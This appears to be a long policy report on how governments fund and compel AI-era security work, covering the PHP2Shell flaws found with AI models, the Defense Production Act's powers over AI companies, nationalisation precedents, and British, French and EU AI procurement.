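AI-assisted research ended the delay. On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began a new audit through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. The programme gave open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models, according to Krazit's *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (2026). Twelve days later, Calif reported that an attacker could use the fault to run code on a server, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and the repair took another 71 days.

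The Foundation and the firms that reported the two flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, planned to release the fix on 22 October. Two days earlier, identifiers for the flaws began circulating online. Calif then accidentally published a video of a working attack (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*). The PHP project released the fix a day early, while distributors were still preparing packages for users. Many sites went offline as a precaution.

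Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The known dates support this, but the margin was small by the end. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the release. The attempt came three days before the identifiers leaked, so the attacker had either found the flaw independently or heard about it earlier. Two groups of defenders had already reported the same flaw on the same day, and an attacker with a similar model could plausibly have found it too.

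Mass attacks did not follow, though SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports limited ones. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asks whether the security industry overreacted. The lack of mass attacks can't settle that question, because the alarm led companies to install the repair or shut their sites. In November, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete PHP2Shell repair.

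More money would have helped but would not have been enough. The Foundation called the two-year delay a "structural failure" and blamed both a lack of resources and the security team's habit of deciding by consensus. Because it was asking companies for donations at the time, it had a reason to stress resources, so its admission about decision-making is more convincing. The researchers' main contribution was to prove that a known fault was dangerous, which made fixing it the top priority.

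AI also increased the security team's workload. Between 1 July and 21 October, the team published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. A grant from Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that Anthropic also supports, pays for extra security staff at the Foundation. *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (Barron, 2026) says the newest of them joined only for a short term. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) asks businesses that use PHP to become sponsors.

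### Biological defence

In biological defence, discovery is a smaller part of the cost. An AI model can help design a vaccine, but people still have to test, manufacture and store it. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* that vaccine research on germs that could cause a pandemic often requires expensive high-security laboratories, because scientists have to work with the germs themselves. They judged the United States poorly prepared for biological threats, even after Covid-19.

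AI companies have already paid for some of the underlying science. Generous and colleagues calculate that, at the rate of progress from 1994 to 2016, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to predict protein shapes as accurately as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. AlphaFold can speed up the search for a treatment, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to manufacture one for an outbreak that may never happen.

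Governments are usually the only large buyers of such treatments. In 2004 the US Congress set aside $5.6 billion under Project BioShield to buy them over ten years. In one early contract, officials agreed to pay a small company, VaxGen, $877.5 million on delivery of an anthrax vaccine. They cancelled the contract in 2006 after VaxGen missed a deadline for a clinical trial. Having a guaranteed buyer had not given VaxGen the money or expertise to finish the vaccine.

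Some protection against outbreaks has to be in place before anyone knows which germ will cause one. DNA manufacturers can check orders for dangerous sequences, but a company that pays for careful checks protects the public more than itself, and a malicious customer can look for a less careful supplier. Generous and colleagues also discuss a network that could produce countermeasures quickly in many places, though they are unsure how well it would work. Even if it succeeded, its value would be hard to measure, because nobody can count the deaths prevented in an outbreak that never started. Results were easier to measure in the AI Cyber Challenge, where the organisers could compare repairs with planted flaws.

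### Testing and securing AI systems

Developers, public institutes and small independent organisations test frontier models. Developers have the best access and the most money, but they benefit from favourable results. Zelikow and colleagues argue that governments need their own testers, because some tests use classified information and hostile states may build models unlike any that American companies sell.

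Congress initially provided little money, up to $10 million for the American testing institute in fiscal 2024. That would have covered about an hour and a quarter of Anthropic's expenses in the third quarter of 2026. The institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, relies on companies to submit models voluntarily. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that the Commerce Department published a page saying that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in submitting models, then quickly took the page down.

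Government testing can produce information that everyone can use. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks, a useful warning for companies that had paid nothing for the test. The benefit is much smaller when a government keeps such results secret.

The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked a free public collection of trusted security tools and guidance as the most cost-effective investment in AI security, and research on getting AI to write safer code as the fifth most important. Anyone could use the results of either, so a private company would struggle to recover its costs. Private firms such as Irregular can more easily make money by testing individual models. But a tester that depends on a developer for both fees and access has a reason to be careful about criticising it, so public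 institutes are still useful even where private testing is available.

### Comparing the ways to pay

| Tool | Who loses money if the work fails | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes | Competing teams | Judges can measure success | Funding stops when the contest ends |
| Advance purchase commitments | The supplier | The buyer can describe the product in advance | A small firm may run out of money first |
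| Grants | The funder | Maintenance and shared tools | Hard to choose the right recipient |
| Free or reserved model access | Mainly the AI developer | Defenders have staff but no strong model | More findings, but no money for repairs |
| Public institutes | Taxpayers | Secret or independent tests | Need access to companies' models |
| Philanthropic funds | Donors | Small projects that need help quickly | Limited, often short-term money |
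| Venture funds | Investors | Tools with paying customers | Little return from free software |

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that does not yet exist if it meets agreed standards. Suppose a government promises $20 million for a defensive tool that costs $10 million to develop, and a firm thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of success:

0.40 × $20 million = $8 million.

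The firm would expect to lose $2 million, so it wouldn't try. With a $4 million grant at the start, it would risk only $6 million of its own money and could expect to make $2 million. A grant might have helped VaxGen in the same way, though it could not have guaranteed that the vaccine would work.

Purchase commitments suit vaccines and testing equipment better than software repairs, because nobody can list undiscovered flaws in advance. A government could pay for each accepted repair, but that might encourage people to fix many trivial problems and leave the hard ones. For software like PHP, the government would do better to pay a maintenance team every year and require it to respond to reports of serious flaws within a set time.

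In the PHP work, a German public grant paid for the audit that led to the first warning, Alpha-Omega's grant paid for staff, and OpenAI's programme gave researchers a powerful model. No funder paid for enough people to complete the repair in 2024. Model access is now the easiest help for AI companies to provide, but it increases the need for maintainers.

### When the same capability serves attack

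The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The systems from DARPA's contest are open source, so criminals can download them too. Even a software fix can help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't updated.

Refusing to fund defensive tools would not keep these abilities from attackers for long. Anthropic said in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. Early access can therefore give defenders some time, but this helps only if they repair flaws and users install the updates. Paying to find flaws without paying to repair them could leave the public less safe if someone stole the list of unrepaired flaws. In May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to maintainers.

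Government agencies also have a conflict of interest, because an intelligence service that finds a software flaw may prefer to exploit it. An agency without an offensive mission should therefore run defensive grants, and the grants should require recipients to report flaws to the software's maintainers. Defensive work in biology calls for more caution, because researchers can't get a vaccine to everyone overnight the way a software company sends an update.

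### Small firms and the large companies' models

Small defensive firms often need a large company's permission to do their best work. Calif audited PHP through OpenAI's programme. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every team $50,000 in model credits. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and models in that round, but only $82,000 of it went on models, so permission may be a bigger obstacle than price.

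A firm can lose access to a model through no fault of its own. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, because it believed users could bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic considered the problem too limited to justify the restrictions. Large developers may also compete with the firms they supply, as Anthropic does through Claude Security. Anthropic decides which security professionals may use its models with fewer safeguards, so its rivals have to ask it for that access.

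The dependence is only partial. Anthropic says many generally available models can already find large numbers of flaws, although they miss the most sophisticated ones. A small firm can use such models for routine work and keep its tools compatible with more than one supplier. It will still be at a disadvantage against an attacker with a better model.

A government could buy model access for small defenders. With $10 million, it could give 200 firms $50,000 of credits each. Credits alone would not give firms access to restricted models, so the government would also need to agree with developers on who qualifies, how much notice a firm gets before losing access, and who hears appeals.

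## Legal powers to direct or take over an AI company

A government that can't get what it needs from an AI company through contracts or money can try to compel the company. The main American law for this is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950 to meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. Later presidents used it for purposes such as expanding missile production and speeding up deliveries of baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic.

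### What remains of the 1950 Act

One of the original Act's seven titles let the government requisition property. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that Congress let that title expire in 1953, along with powers over wages, prices, labour disputes and consumer credit. The Act therefore no longer lets a president take over a company. Title I still lets the government put defence orders first, Title III lets it finance production, and Title VII covers information gathering and agreements with industry.

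Most of these powers lapse unless Congress renews them, as it has done at least 53 times. They lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, and again in October and November 2025. A stopgap funding law has moved their expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). It passed 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). Four provisions never lapse, including the ones that protect suppliers from lawsuits and allow voluntary agreements.

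The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would extend the Defense Production Act's powers to 2031 but allow Title I orders only in response to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. At present the president only has to consider an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, and Davidson's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding it to the annual defence bill. The new condition might not restrict a president much, because dozens of declared national emergencies are usually in force at once.

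### A priority order for computing power

If the Pentagon needed 10,000 AI chips for 90 days and the cloud companies had none free, a Pentagon contracting officer would send one of them an order with a priority rating and a delivery date. The Commerce Department runs this system of priority orders and has authorised the Pentagon to place its own. The rating is DO for most defence work and DX for a few programmes of the highest urgency.

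The company must normally accept a rated order. It may refuse if the Pentagon won't meet its regular terms of sale or wants something it doesn't supply. Once it accepts, it has to put the Pentagon ahead of customers with unrated orders if it can't otherwise meet the delivery date. A DX order also goes ahead of a DO order. The company chooses which unrated customers lose their machines, and would probably start with those who pay less because they accept interruption. Wilful disobedience can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The prison term would concern a cloud company's executives far more than the fine would affect the company.

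The Pentagon pays the ordinary price, because the company may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one. At the illustrative rate of $2.50 per chip per hour:

10,000 × 24 hours × 90 days × $2.50 = $54 million.

The government owes the displaced customers nothing. If one customer had been using all 10,000 chips and had to rent replacements at $4 an hour each, it would pay an extra $32.4 million over the 90 days. It would struggle to recover that from the cloud company, because the Act protects suppliers from damages for failures caused by obeying an order. However, in 1996 the Supreme Court held that the Act gave the makers of Agent Orange, a Vietnam War herbicide, a defence against lawsuits but no right to have the government cover their costs.

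The displaced customer could be another AI developer. Anthropic, for example, rents much of its computing power, so an order that helps the military run one company's model could slow a competitor on which the military may later depend. An allocation order would spread the burden, for instance by making every large cloud company set aside 3 per cent of its chips for defence. Before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without causing appreciable hardship. Because memory makers are sold out, that finding would be easier to support for AI chips than for most goods.

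### Finance, surveys and voluntary agreements

Under Title III of the Defense Production Act, the government can lend money, guarantee loans, subsidise production and promise to buy the output. Congress must normally pass a law to authorise purchases or subsidies totalling more than $50 million for one shortage. It has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal 2020, $10 billion of it for the pandemic. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion more for fiscal 2027, including $6.8 billion for critical chemicals and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions.

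Recent Defense Production Act spending has gone mainly to energy. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that coal plants, a coal export terminal, a gas pipeline and power lines could together receive up to $592 million from a $1 billion fund in the 2025 reconciliation law. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announces up to another $150 million for oil refineries. Some of this could help data centres get electricity. But the whole fund would cover only about five days of Anthropic's expenses, so Title III is better suited to funding a bottleneck, such as a factory for electrical transformers, than to paying for model training.

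In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticises presidents of both parties for turning a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. The energy awards support this criticism. Roll Call found that officials announced several alongside Republican candidates in competitive races, weeks before the midterm elections. Congress made such uses easier by repeatedly widening the Act's definition of national defence (Congressional Research Service, *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*).

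Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies. Officials usually use it to survey an industry. A Pentagon and Commerce Department survey of about 500 manufacturers on 3D printing, listed by Newsroom America in November 2026, is probably an example. President Biden used the Act more ambitiously in 2023, ordering developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the statute did not change, so a later president could try a similar order.

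Title VII also allows competitors to make agreements that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. The president must first find that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". Trump used those words about munitions in a June 2026 memorandum quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. AI developers could use such an agreement to warn each other of attempted thefts, or plan how one would take over another's military work after a failure. Joining is voluntary, so this part of the Act would be the least likely to drive researchers away.

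### Could the Act change what a model does?

Hegseth wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. He never carried out his threat to use the Act, so no court has decided whether it would have allowed him to. The answer would probably depend on whether the Pentagon ordered the existing model, a waiver of Anthropic's terms, or a retrained model.

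An order for the existing model on its existing terms would have been an ordinary use of Title I. An order forcing Anthropic to waive its two usage limits is more doubtful. The government could point out that Title I lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could answer that the regulations allow a supplier to insist on its regular terms of sale, which include its usage policy. But Anthropic had already relaxed that policy for the Pentagon, so it would have struggled to present the remaining limits as standard terms. The two limits were only contractual, so waiving them would not have required changing the product.

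Forced retraining has much weaker legal support. Title I applies to companies "capable" of filling an order, and the regulations let a supplier refuse to provide something it doesn't sell. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on several years of technical work at a frontier developer to argue that the government couldn't specify the model it wanted, because nobody fully understands how training a model in values affects its intelligence. That goes a little too far, because the disputed draft of OpenAI's agreement called for "minimal refusal rates", which testers can measure, though it would be harder to show that the retrained model was otherwise as good as before.

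In March 2020, President Trump used the Defense Production Act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it had never sold. This is the best-known precedent for ordering a company to make a new product, but General Motors was already preparing to build the ventilators with a specialist manufacturer. The order therefore didn't test whether the Act can force an unwilling company to do so.

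Anthropic could also have raised a free speech objection, arguing that deciding what a model will and won't write resembles an editor's choices. The 2026 court rulings concerned the company's public advocacy, so they didn't decide that question. A court could order Anthropic to deliver a model, but the government couldn't use the Act to make a particular researcher train it, because Title I excludes contracts of employment.

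On this reading, the Act gives the Pentagon a good claim to priority access, an arguable claim to a waiver and a weak claim to a retrained model. Even if a claim succeeded, the benefit might not last. jhallard expects a model obtained by force to fall behind the best closed models within a quarter, and the company would have little reason to help improve it.

### From licences to state ownership

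New laws could give the government much more control than the Act does. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how licensing might develop. At first, companies would notify the government before any training run above 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold meant to capture only the largest models. Later they would submit a risk assessment, and eventually they would need approval, as rocket companies do before a launch. The government could enforce this by denying advanced chips to companies that didn't comply. Belfield acknowledges that the approach would make less sense if better methods let developers build dangerous models with much less computing.

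Approval could also come at release, when regulators would test the finished model and could require more safeguards before the public got access. The executive order of June 2026 rejected compulsory approval in favour of voluntary review, but The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access anyway. The restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 that summer was closer to compulsion. Amazon's cloud division reportedly warned officials about a way around the model's safeguards, and several agencies then seem to have improvised a decision, though it was unclear who had the authority to make it.

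Security directives would set rules for how developers guard their models, whether or not those developers sold anything to the Pentagon, so the rules would also cover Anthropic. Belfield also describes a way to enforce limits on training. An auditor would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre, and a chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing.

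In a government-owned, contractor-operated facility, the state owns the site and equipment while a company or university hires the staff and runs the work. The United States makes much of its ammunition and maintains its nuclear weapons this way. It could do the same with AI by owning a secure data centre and paying a developer to run models there. If the developer left, the government would keep the building and the chips and could hire another operator, but it would keep the model only if the contract gave it rights to the weights.

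Belfield's most ambitious proposal is for the United States, its allies and private companies to train frontier models together. The partnership would start with a pilot, expand if that worked, and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Belfield expected training to cost more than almost any company could pay, since a run in 2030 might need 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. Private investors have so far been willing to pay more than Belfield assumed, as Anthropic's computing commitments show. Security and shared control are therefore better reasons for a partnership than a shortage of private money.

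Full nationalisation would make the state the owner of an AI company. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. A 1948 law lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, but it covers "articles or materials", so it may not apply to an AI service. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for private property it takes. At the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic sought when it went public, buying the company would cost nearly as much as the Pentagon requested for fiscal 2027.

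### Checking the soft nationalisation thesis

According to the soft nationalisation thesis, set out in 2024, the United States will gain control of frontier AI through a growing set of separate measures and will take ownership only as a last resort. Its supporters expected national security concerns to drive this process. Events in the two years since then partly support the thesis.

| Measure the thesis expected | Position in late 2026 |
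|---|---|
| Government oversight | Biden's reporting order revoked; voluntary reviews since June 2026 |
| Joint military projects | Eight companies signed up for classified networks |
| Limits on release | Fable 5 temporarily restricted |
| Security rules | Required by law for Pentagon contractors, but unfinished |
| Public shareholdings | Discussed, with none yet in a frontier developer |
| Limits on training | None |
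| Government managers inside companies | None |

The forecast was right about ownership. Trump has ruled out nationalising the leading companies, yet government influence over them has grown. The forecast was less accurate about how that would happen. Oversight weakened in 2025 before increasing again, and when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the government pushed it out of military work instead of controlling it more closely. Some supporters of the forecast also expected civilian products to remain fairly free of government control, yet Fable 5 was a public model.

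The thesis is hard to disprove because almost any contract, security rule or safety test can count as a step towards nationalisation. A stricter standard is whether the government can stop a training run, block a release or force a company to serve it. The government has no established power to stop a training run. It did something close to blocking a release with Fable 5, and it threatened to force a company to serve it but did not try. By that standard, the companies remain largely independent.

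The Cairo Review expects government control to grow in stages, starting with reporting, then conditions on release, then priority access and classified development. It considers a formal takeover likely only after a crisis or if these milder measures fail. Possible triggers include a Chinese breakthrough, a dangerous new capability, or a major training run that officials discover too late. The military's growing dependence on AI could also be a trigger, even without a sudden event. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

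### Two precedents, DuPont and Rolls-Royce

People who want a state AI project often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The army directed it, but contractors did much of the work. DuPont designed, built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington state for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory. The project is good evidence that private organisations can do excellent work under tight state control.

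The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to taking over an existing industry. DuPont had no plutonium business to lose, no other customers for the product and no investors who had paid for the research. The government financed the project from the start, during a war that most of the scientists wanted to help win. Frontier AI companies already own their models and sell them to millions of customers, and their researchers can find another employer within days.

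Britain contributed scientists and early research to the Manhattan Project under a wartime agreement with President Roosevelt, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most of the sharing between the two countries. An ally asked to put its money and best researchers into an American-led AI project would therefore want rights that a later Congress or president couldn't easily cancel.

Britain's nationalisation of Rolls-Royce in 1971 is closer to a takeover of an AI company in one respect, because the state acquired a working company with commercial customers. A Conservative government that had promised not to prop up failing firms bought the aero-engine business within weeks of the company's collapse. Public ownership didn't stop its engineers from producing competitive technology. The engine that had ruined the company became a commercial success, and the state sold Rolls-Royce to investors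 in 1987.

Rolls-Royce is a better precedent for taking over a failed AI company than a healthy one. It was bankrupt, so its owners had little power to resist and the price was low. Its engineers had few other places in Britain to design large jet engines, and its designs could sell for decades. A healthy AI company would cost far more, its staff could leave more easily, and its current model might be out of date before the two sides agreed on compensation.

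### Whether public control would be better

The first argument for public control is that voters have a more legitimate claim than a few executives and investors to decide how AI develops, if it can alter the balance of military power or put large numbers of people out of work. Ordinary shareholders can't always restrain those executives, because special shares give a small group control of companies such as Anthropic. A company that refuses a dangerous military use today could also accept it under new management, and the public would have no vote on the change.

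Public control could also improve safety. A company that pauses to study a risk may lose customers to a competitor, a pressure that a single public project would not face. Belfield thinks an allied partnership would be safer and less open to misuse than a project run by one country or by large technology companies, partly because several governments would be watching. That advantage would disappear if the partners saw themselves as racing China. The Cairo Review warns that China already has reason to treat American AI companies as part of a national security project, and closer state control would give it more reason to do so.

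Public ownership makes a pause possible, but a state owner might not choose caution either. The Pentagon has put speed first in its own AI strategy and pressed its suppliers to remove limits.

jhallard's main objection is that control would destroy what the government was trying to acquire. In an imagined confrontation, a company forced to remove its model's refusals loses three or four key researchers. Teams have to reorganise, investors grow nervous, and the government ends up guaranteeing the company's debts in return for board seats. By then the leading models come from somewhere else. jhallard also cites Meta, which hired star researchers at enormous expense and still had not caught up with the leading American developers by early 2026. That suggests a government couldn't simply buy a replacement team.

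This scenario is plausible but invented, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Researchers resigned from Google and OpenAI over military work without visibly slowing either company. Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly after its fight with the Pentagon, so political risk alone didn't drive away its customers or investors. But neither case involved a government giving orders inside a laboratory, which would probably provoke more departures. Even a modest delay could be serious, since jhallard put the American lead over Chinese developers at about seven months.

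A more serious objection is that a takeover would concentrate power in the executive, because this would be a problem even if the takeover worked perfectly. Anthropic could refuse to support mass domestic surveillance because it was a separate company with its own income, whereas the managers of a state laboratory would answer to the officials asking for it. The courts disagree about whether the administration punished Anthropic for its speech, but a government that owned the leading models would have far stronger ways to punish its critics.

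Congress could reduce this danger by passing a law to create a public AI body. The law could ban particular uses, give board members fixed terms and let courts review disputed orders. An emergency takeover would probably lack those protections, because officials would be acting quickly and would want as few restrictions as possible.

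## How Britain, Europe and China support their AI suppliers

An American president can threaten most leading AI companies with the Defense Production Act because they are American. British and French ministers have no such power over OpenAI or Anthropic, and US officials can restrict what both companies sell abroad. European governments are therefore trying to reduce their dependence on American suppliers. China has strong developers of its own, so its leaders have to make these companies serve the state without ruining them.

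| | Britain | France | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main suppliers | American developers, Palantir, small British firms | Mistral, Thales, Safran, Airbus | Companies chosen by each member state | State-owned arms groups, universities, private firms |
| Public money | £500m fund; £1.1bn hardware plan | Price of the Mistral agreement not public | About €30bn planned for computing centres | State investment funds; many small military contracts |
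| Control gained | First refusal on some later investments | Models can run on the ministry's own machines | Conditions on grants and loans | Licensing, data rules, party influence |
| If a foreign supplier withdraws | Loses access to the best models | Keeps Mistral's models, but needs foreign chips | Effect differs by country | Keeps its models, but has fewer advanced chips |

### Britain's small stakes and large American suppliers

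Britain gets its most capable models from American companies. Google DeepMind has a large London office but is owned by an American company, Google. In 2025 the British government signed legally non-binding memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, mainly on using AI in public services. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir. Palantir planned to invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain, and the ministry and the company would look for military work worth up to £750 million over five years.

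Military demand for AI is likely to grow. In the Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, the British government promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" linking sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. Its industrial strategy that year included the country's first long-term plan for digital technology, according to the *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026).

The Sovereign AI Unit is the main way the state invests in British AI companies. Its UK Sovereign AI Fund has £500 million and usually invests £1 million to £10 million at a time. It also offers companies up to a million hours of AI chip time. In April 2026 the UK government announced the unit's first shareholding, in the infrastructure company Callosum. Six other startups received time on public supercomputers, and the unit got a right of first refusal on future investments in some of them. In November the unit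 invested in Fractile, which designs AI chips (the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026)), and in Agon, which makes autonomous defence systems (the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026)).

These sums can help a startup, but they can't produce a competitor to Anthropic. *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant*, a US government market note, values the whole £500 million fund at $675 million. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of about $190 million a day, that would cover:

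$675 million ÷ $190 million ≈ 3.6 days of expenses.

Much of the larger sum announced for hardware, £1.1 billion, is also unspent. The government published its plan for the money on 8 June 2026 (the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026)). The plan includes £750 million for a national supercomputer, which the government has not yet built. Of that, £400 million is for chips, including a £150 million advance commitment to buy new designs from startups and British firms (the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*).

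The first contracts from a separate £180 million procurement programme came on 2 December 2026. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) lists two winners, whose contracts total £5.1 million, less than 3 per cent of the programme. Arondite will get £3.1 million to let the armed forces swap AI models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. The Royal Navy and two other units already use its software. Doubleword will get £2 million over 18 months to run open-weight models for the government on British infrastructure, and hopes to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. Both companies keep the intellectual property they create.

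These two contracts could do more than the larger schemes to protect Britain if an American developer withdrew. But swapping models helps only if officials have already approved and tested a good replacement. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting similarly argues in SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* that a country using open models and domestic hosting may have "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty" if foreign companies still control the most capable AI.

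A parliamentary committee has warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technology. The White House has reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers, which gives the warning some support.

### France's agreement with Mistral

France has a national supplier in Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose models. The Ministry of the Armed Forces signed a first agreement with the company in March 2025. A three-year framework agreement followed in December, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. The framework agreement covers general models, AI assistants and tools for searching documents.

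All of France's armed services can use Mistral's products, as can public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). The armed forces ministry's defence AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the arrangement. Thierry (2026), in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*, describes uses including drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running a unit of military robots called Pendragon. Thierry interviewed an AMIAD official, and the agency has an interest in showing that the partnership works.

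The price of the Mistral agreement is not public, but a related contract gives some idea of the scale of French spending. Airbus (2025) announced that it would receive up to €50 million to add AI to the weapons, communications and cybersecurity systems it supplies to the French forces.

The agreement's main benefit for France is control over where the models run. Mistral can install them on the ministry's computers or in a private cloud, so the military could probably keep using the installed copies if the company failed or was sold. The ministry also has its own engineers and computers. In October 2024 AMIAD was about to hire its hundredth engineer, and the ministry was acquiring what it called Europe's largest classified computing capacity for AI (French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Le ministère des Armées et des Anciens combattants se dote* (2024)).

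France has also changed its buying rules to favour suppliers it trusts. On 19 June 2026 the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an essential security interest, putting it in the same category as nuclear deterrence, intelligence and cryptography. According to the ministry's statement, reproduced in AASSDN's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), this allows exceptional purchasing procedures under EU law. Vautrin said they could cut some delays from months to weeks. The United States, by contrast, used a national security finding in 2026 to push a leading AI company out of military work.

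Faster buying could leave France dependent on a few national companies. To limit that risk, the arms procurement agency is rewriting its contract clauses to require open architectures, so that military systems can accept AI from startups and AMIAD (La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026)).

Mistral, like American developers, still needs commercial customers. Airbus signed an aviation agreement with Mistral in May 2026 and extended the partnership to cybersecurity in November, according to La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026). RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, judges that France cannot match the spending of the AI superpowers. Mistral also relies on American-designed chips, so France would still be vulnerable if the United States restricted their export.

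### Arcadia and the limits of European pooling

NATO bought Palantir's Maven Smart System in 2025, and France wants to offer its allies an alternative. The French system, Arcadia, uses AI to combine data from satellites, drones and other sensors into one picture for commanders. Mistral, Safran, Thales and Airbus helped develop it. Euronews (2026) reported that the French army planned to try it at a NATO exercise in Poland in June.

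German officials worry that Arcadia would replace dependence on an American company with dependence on French ones. TNW's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports* describes internal German notes stating that Arcadia "must not undermine national efforts" to build a German platform. Mistral has warned European customers for two years that a foreign supplier can cut them off, and that warning also applies to German customers of Mistral, a French company.

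France also asked the European Commission to treat Arcadia as a project of common European interest. The Commission had earmarked €3.3 million for Arcadia but decided it didn't meet the criteria. Officials considered the project too French, according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026). France can apply again once the project is further along. The grant was small, but official European status would have made Arcadia easier to sell to other governments.

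The EU has much more money for defence in general. Its European Defence Fund has more than €7 billion for joint research and development from 2021 to 2027, and a newer scheme, SAFE, can lend member states up to €150 billion to buy equipment. SAFE favours European suppliers by generally limiting components from outside the EU and a few partner countries to 35 per cent of a product's cost.

TNW notes that the EU's content rules cover hardware in detail but barely mention software. A cost-based limit also works poorly for AI. If a €10 million command system contains an American model costing €500,000, the model is only 5 per cent of the cost, so the system falls well within the limit. But the system may be useless if the American developer withdraws. A better test would be whether the buyer could keep the system working with a different model.

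The EU's largest AI plan is to build large computing centres. In November 2026, Xinhua reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had said Europe plans seven of these AI "gigafactories" at a total cost of about €30 billion, or roughly €4.3 billion each. The four largest American cloud companies spent about six times that total in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The gigafactories were still being planned in November. If Europe builds them, its developers and researchers will have more computing power at home, but the armed forces will still need secure facilities for classified work and a good model to run there. The gigafactories will probably need foreign-designed chips.

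France and Germany are still looking for a compromise. Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron agreed in July to explore a shared digital system for European armed forces, using Arcadia "as well as comparable German solutions". That wording left open whose system they would use. Earlier in 2026, plans for a fighter jet under a joint Franco-German-Spanish programme had collapsed after years of disputes between the companies.

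### Military-civil fusion in China

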